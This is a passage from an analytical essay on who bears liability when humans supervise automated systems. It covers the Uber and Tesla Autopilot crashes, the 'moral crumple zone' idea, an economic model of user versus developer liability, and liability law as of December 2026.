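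Uber had also made it harder to stay attentive. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had already supervised the car on the same route 73 times. Uber filmed its operators but seldom watched the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. The company had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

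When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it took precautions that it could evidently have taken earlier. It put a second employee back in the car, kept Volvo's braking switched on and installed a camera that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Visual Expert, a website about human perception in accidents, calls it surprising that the agency put Vasquez first after documenting so much about the company. The agency's chairman, quoted in the trade magazine ISHN, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

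Prosecutors charged only the supervisor, Vasquez. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

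### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was both supervisor and deployer because he was using his own car, and Tesla was the developer.

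Tesla had good reasons to blame McGee. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) states that he had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He admitted that he had looked down, that he would otherwise have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, and that reacting to stop signs was his job, not the car's. An expert for the victims accepted that he might have crashed even without Autopilot.

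The victims' side argued that Tesla had made this kind of inattention too easy. The owner's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and similar roads, but the software let drivers use it on this road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV but didn't sound an alarm or make an emergency stop, although the two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the braking. In three months, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot records when a driver repeatedly ignores warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system.

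The victims' lawyers said the car should have had software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions.

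The trial also covered Tesla's marketing, according to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies. One Tesla commercial included the line "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, though he said he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas hands-free.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla must pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Stempel, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). If the $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, so the verdict didn't decide what he paid.

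Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the case as pending in August.

Tesla (2025) had asked Bloom to find that its car wasn't defective and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also argued that Florida law ruled out punitive damages, or at least capped them at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would make the total it owed about $170 million. It argued that the US Constitution set a lower limit, equal to that share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

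Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no basis because the jury mainly blamed the driver. This is unconvincing, because a company can be reckless even if someone else behaved worse. Tesla's better argument is that the car met the industry's standards at the time. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the award might not survive an appeal, but calls the verdict a warning to Tesla that juries may not accept its strategy of blaming the driver.

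### Were the drivers moral crumple zones?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argued, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were struggling with.

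A moral crumple zone is someone who had little control over an outcome but takes a disproportionate share of the blame for it. Vasquez fits the part about blame well, since she was the only person prosecutors charged, although Uber had made many of the decisions that led to the crash. She fits the part about control less well, because she could brake or steer at any moment, had time to do so, and chose to stream a television show. However, Uber decided how long she worked alone, how repetitive the route was and whether anyone would notice if she stopped watching. She deserved some of the blame, but that doesn't explain why nobody at Uber was held accountable for the rest.

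McGee had even more control than Vasquez, since his own foot was on the accelerator. The jury blamed him more than Tesla but still made Tesla pay, so blaming the driver did not fully protect the company. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial where that defense worked. The driver in that fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The driver's side brought that case, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, and a jury can hardly fault bystanders for failing to supervise the car. Nor can it fault people for failing to supervise an AI that refuses their insurance claims.

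The type of proceeding probably matters too. Criminal prosecutors usually have to prove what a particular person did and how culpable they were, and this is easiest to prove against the person closest to the harm. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage among several parties, and victims' lawyers have a strong incentive to pursue a defendant who can pay. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that supervisors are more likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over in criminal cases and workplace discipline than in lawsuits over compensation.

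An insurance reviewer with thirty seconds for each file would fit Elish's description better than either driver, because even a conscientious reviewer couldn't do the job in that time.

### Making the user or the developer pay

The liability rule a court applies to one accident also affects what people do before the next one. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare rules by whether they encourage users to check an AI's output and developers to improve it. Their "user" makes the decision and pays for the checking, so combines the roles of supervisor and deployer.

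In the model, the user chooses between a safe option, which is worth nothing, and a risky one worth *V*. For example, a doctor might be deciding whether to give a treatment. With probability *r*, the risky option does harm *H* to somebody else, where *H* is larger than *V*. If that happens, the user also loses *d* through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

The AI recommends one of the options. With probability *a* its output is reliable, and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise the recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so the AI is right in (1 + *a*)/2 of cases. For a cost of *k*, the user can check the output, and this exposes an unreliable one with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to raise *a*, but buyers can't see whether it has done so. (The paper writes *q* for *r* and *p* for *a*.)

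If the user is liable, every cost and benefit of the decision falls on them, so they check whenever a check is worth its cost to society. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because buyers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see and the developer owes nothing when the AI is wrong. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the AI, but the user can follow a bad recommendation and leave the developer to pay for the harm.

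De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can yield higher combined profits for user and developer only if two conditions hold. Checking must be worth its cost, and the AI's initial accuracy must be high enough that the AI is worth using but low enough that a liable user would check it. Combined profits also measure the benefit to society if damages cover the whole harm.

They illustrate this with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *r* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, and with a formula for what it costs to improve the AI. Putting these values into their equations gives the following results:

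| How often the AI is right at first | What a liable user does | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 57% | Ignores the AI | Neither, since nobody uses it |
| 57% to 83% | Checks its recommendations to take the risk | User liability |
| 83% to 95% | Checks its recommendations to take the risk | Developer liability |
| More than 95% | Follows it without checking | Developer liability |

When the AI is right between 83% and 95% of the time, a liable user would still check, but society gains more from the improvements that a liable developer would make. Even if a check cost a hundredth as much, user liability would be better only when the AI was right less than about 89% of the time.

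These thresholds depend on invented numbers, so they are no guide to when a real legislature should change its law. But the trend suggests that the case for making the developer pay grows stronger as the AI improves and users stop checking it.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that buyers can't see how accurate the AI is. If they can, user liability gives the best outcome in the model, because a liable user will pay more for an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Reliable public figures on error rates would therefore strengthen the case for holding deployers liable. When a firm like Allianz builds its own system, the conflict largely disappears, because the firm that pays for the checks can also pay to improve the AI.

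Under developer liability, better supervision by users may lead developers to improve their AI less than they should. If users catch 80% of unreliable outputs, making the AI more reliable saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would if users caught none.

A court can also divide the loss, as the jury did in *Benavides*. In the model, raising the user's share gives the user more reason to check the AI and the developer less reason to improve it. Suppose Tesla always paid for 33% of the harm from such crashes. A safety feature that cost $50 a car and prevented $120 of harm per car would save Tesla only about $40 in damages, so Tesla would have reason to add it only if buyers would pay for it.

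Punitive damages can correct for harm that a company never has to pay for. In Tesla's case, they bring the total it owes to 5.7 times its share of the compensation. That total would be about right for this purpose if Tesla normally had to pay for one in six of the crashes for which it was partly responsible. Nobody knows the true fraction, and the jury was punishing Tesla rather than estimating that fraction.

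### Freeing the user who supervised

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise that makes the developer liable if the user checked the AI's output, and the user liable otherwise. This seems fair to a conscientious supervisor, and it gives users a stronger reason to check than either simpler rule does. It also means plain user liability is the better rule in fewer cases. Plain user liability can do better only if users care little about their reputation and nobody can prove what a check found.

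When checking an AI's decisions protects users from liability, they may check too much, even when a check is unlikely to improve the decision. If the AI is very accurate, users instead stop checking and accept the liability, so the developer pays nothing and has no reason to improve its product.

The rule is also hard to enforce. If a court can prove that the user checked the output but not what the user found, a user who cares little about reputation may find that it is unreliable, go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay. De Chiara and colleagues warn that proving such facts may be impossible or very expensive.

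In practice, a deployer could have supervisors sign decisions without properly checking them, which would be cheaper than any option in the model. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, and a court that accepted a signature as proof of supervision would have freed Cigna from liability after 1.2 seconds of a doctor's work. How often supervisors catch planted errors would be better evidence, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had checked the victim's file carefully.

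### When the person liable can't pay

The model assumes that whoever is liable can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell examined what happens when they can't. People can't lose more than they have, so someone with $20,000 has no more financial reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm than to avoid causing $20,000.

Suppose each check costs a supervisor $6 and finds 80% of errors, and each error would do $100,000 of harm. A supervisor who can pay for the full harm has a financial reason to check until the AI errs less than about once in 13,000 cases, which is also when checks stop being worthwhile for society. A supervisor with only $20,000 to lose has a financial reason to stop once the AI errs less than about once in 2,700 cases. If, in addition, only one in five missed errors is traced to that supervisor, the threshold is about one in 530. At error rates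 between one in 530 and one in 13,000, society would then benefit from checks that the supervisor has no financial reason to make.

Shavell showed that the problem is less severe if people are liable only when they were careless. A supervisor who checks is then not liable, even if they miss the error. Suppose a supervisor who skipped the check had to pay for any error that got through, including those a check would have missed. If they had $20,000 to lose and every error were traced, they would have reason to check until the AI erred less than about once in 3,300 cases, a small improvement on one in 2,700.

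Deployers can be judgment-proof too, because the same software fault can harm many people. A fault that wrongly denies care to 1,000 patients, at $100,000 each, does $100 million of harm. A small insurer might go bankrupt long before paying for all of it. A larger deployer could hire a contractor with few assets to do the reviewing and argue that the contractor is responsible. De Chiara and colleagues cite work by Hay and Spier, who found that it can be useful to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't.

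### The law in December 2026

In most common-law countries, an employer is liable for harm its staff carelessly cause in the course of their work. German law lets an employer avoid liability if it can show that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care. Employers rarely recover the money from the employee. For the victim, employer liability largely solves the problem that a supervisor may be unable to pay, and it gives the deployer a reason to organise the work better. A victim can also argue that the deployer was itself negligent, for instance by giving each reviewer 960 files a day.

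Making an insurer liable for its reviewers' decisions exposes it only to the damages a court can award. A federal law called ERISA limits what most Americans insured through a private employer can recover for a wrongful refusal to little more than the benefit, and sometimes their legal fees. If an insurer wrongly refuses to cover ten treatments worth $5,000 each and one patient sues and wins, it pays the $5,000 it already owed and keeps the other $45,000.

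The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, mainly affects developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The developer owes the victim no less if someone else, such as a supervisor, also contributed to the damage. Under Florida's rule in *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed compensation only for its own 33%.

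The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If Frances Walter had lived in the EU and the end of her care had damaged her health, she might have had a claim against the developer of a newer version of the algorithm. But she couldn't have used the directive to recover her nursing-home bills, nor could Laura have used it to recover AUD 250 for a wrongly refused claim.

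A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue a careless deployer. If a claimant showed that the deployer of a high-risk system had not monitored it as the instructions required, a court could have presumed that this failure caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

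The withdrawn directive might not have helped much in cases where human review was only nominal. Its preamble said there was no need to cover harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only provided advice, because the claimant could trace the harm to a person. A deployer could therefore have argued that a reviewer's signature took the case outside the directive.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still blame someone else. A developer can blame the deployer, and both can blame the supervisor, so the law doesn't prevent moral crumple zones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

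Insurers are limiting what they will pay for. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These probably wouldn't apply to an algorithm that only predicts how long a patient will need care. For policies that protect directors and professionals, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

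These exclusions can help or harm supervision, depending on the deployer's wealth. A rich firm has more reason to prevent losses it must pay for itself, but a poor one may become unable to compensate anyone. It would be more useful for insurers to cover AI but charge less to deployers whose reviewers catch a high share of planted errors, because this could reward careful supervision before anyone was harmed.

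### Who gains by paying for checks

The supervisor checks the AI's decisions, but someone else usually decides how much time the supervisor has to do so. A liability rule therefore has to make checking worthwhile for whoever pays for that time.

| Rule | Who gains by paying for checks | Where proof tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor pays personally | Hardly anyone, since the supervisor has little money and the deployer avoids the loss | Showing which supervisor missed the error |
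| The employer pays for careless staff | The deployer | Showing that a careful reviewer would have caught the error |
| EU product liability | The developer | Showing that software which rarely errs is defective |
| ERISA's limit on damages | Nobody, unless most patients sue | Few patients bring a case at all |
| The user pays unless it supervised | The deployer, but only for checks that a court will recognise | Telling a real check from a signature |
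| California's AB 316 | Whoever another rule makes liable | Fault and causation, as before |

When the AI errs once in 1,000 cases and the deployer bears 10% of the harm, a human check that costs $6 saves the deployer an average of $8. If insurance covers 90% of the deployer's losses at a fixed premium, the same check saves it only 80 cents, so the deployer gains by cutting checks. The insurer now benefits most from the checks, but it doesn't employ the reviewers.

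A liable developer has the same difficulty but can address it by contract. If the developer bore that 10% instead, each check would save it $8. It could afford to give the deployer a $6 discount per file in return for proper checks, or it could set a maximum caseload in its instructions. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to include a limit it would otherwise leave out, provided it can find out whether the deployer complies.

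All this depends on victims proving their cases, which they often can't do because the company they are suing usually holds the evidence. According to the news site Electrek, the judge in *Benavides* sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct over crash data that the company had said didn't exist. Few people with a refused insurance claim could afford the lawyers and experts needed to uncover similar evidence. Even a thorough official investigation may not help, since US law bars victims from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

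Causation can be harder still to prove, especially for errors that reviewers often miss. In a negligence case, the victim normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If careful reviewers catch 80% of errors of this kind, the victim can argue that a proper check would probably have caught this one. If they catch only 40%, a proper check would probably have missed it, and the deployer may win even if nobody reviewed the decision.

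A deployer may also prefer not to know how often its reviewers catch errors. If it tests them with planted errors and finds that they catch only one in ten, a victim's lawyer may obtain the result and use it in court. A deployer that never runs the test has no result to disclose. Courts or legislatures could remove this advantage by presuming that the review was inadequate, and that a proper one would have prevented the harm, unless the deployer can produce recent results from tests run at normal workloads. Poor results could still be used against the deployer.
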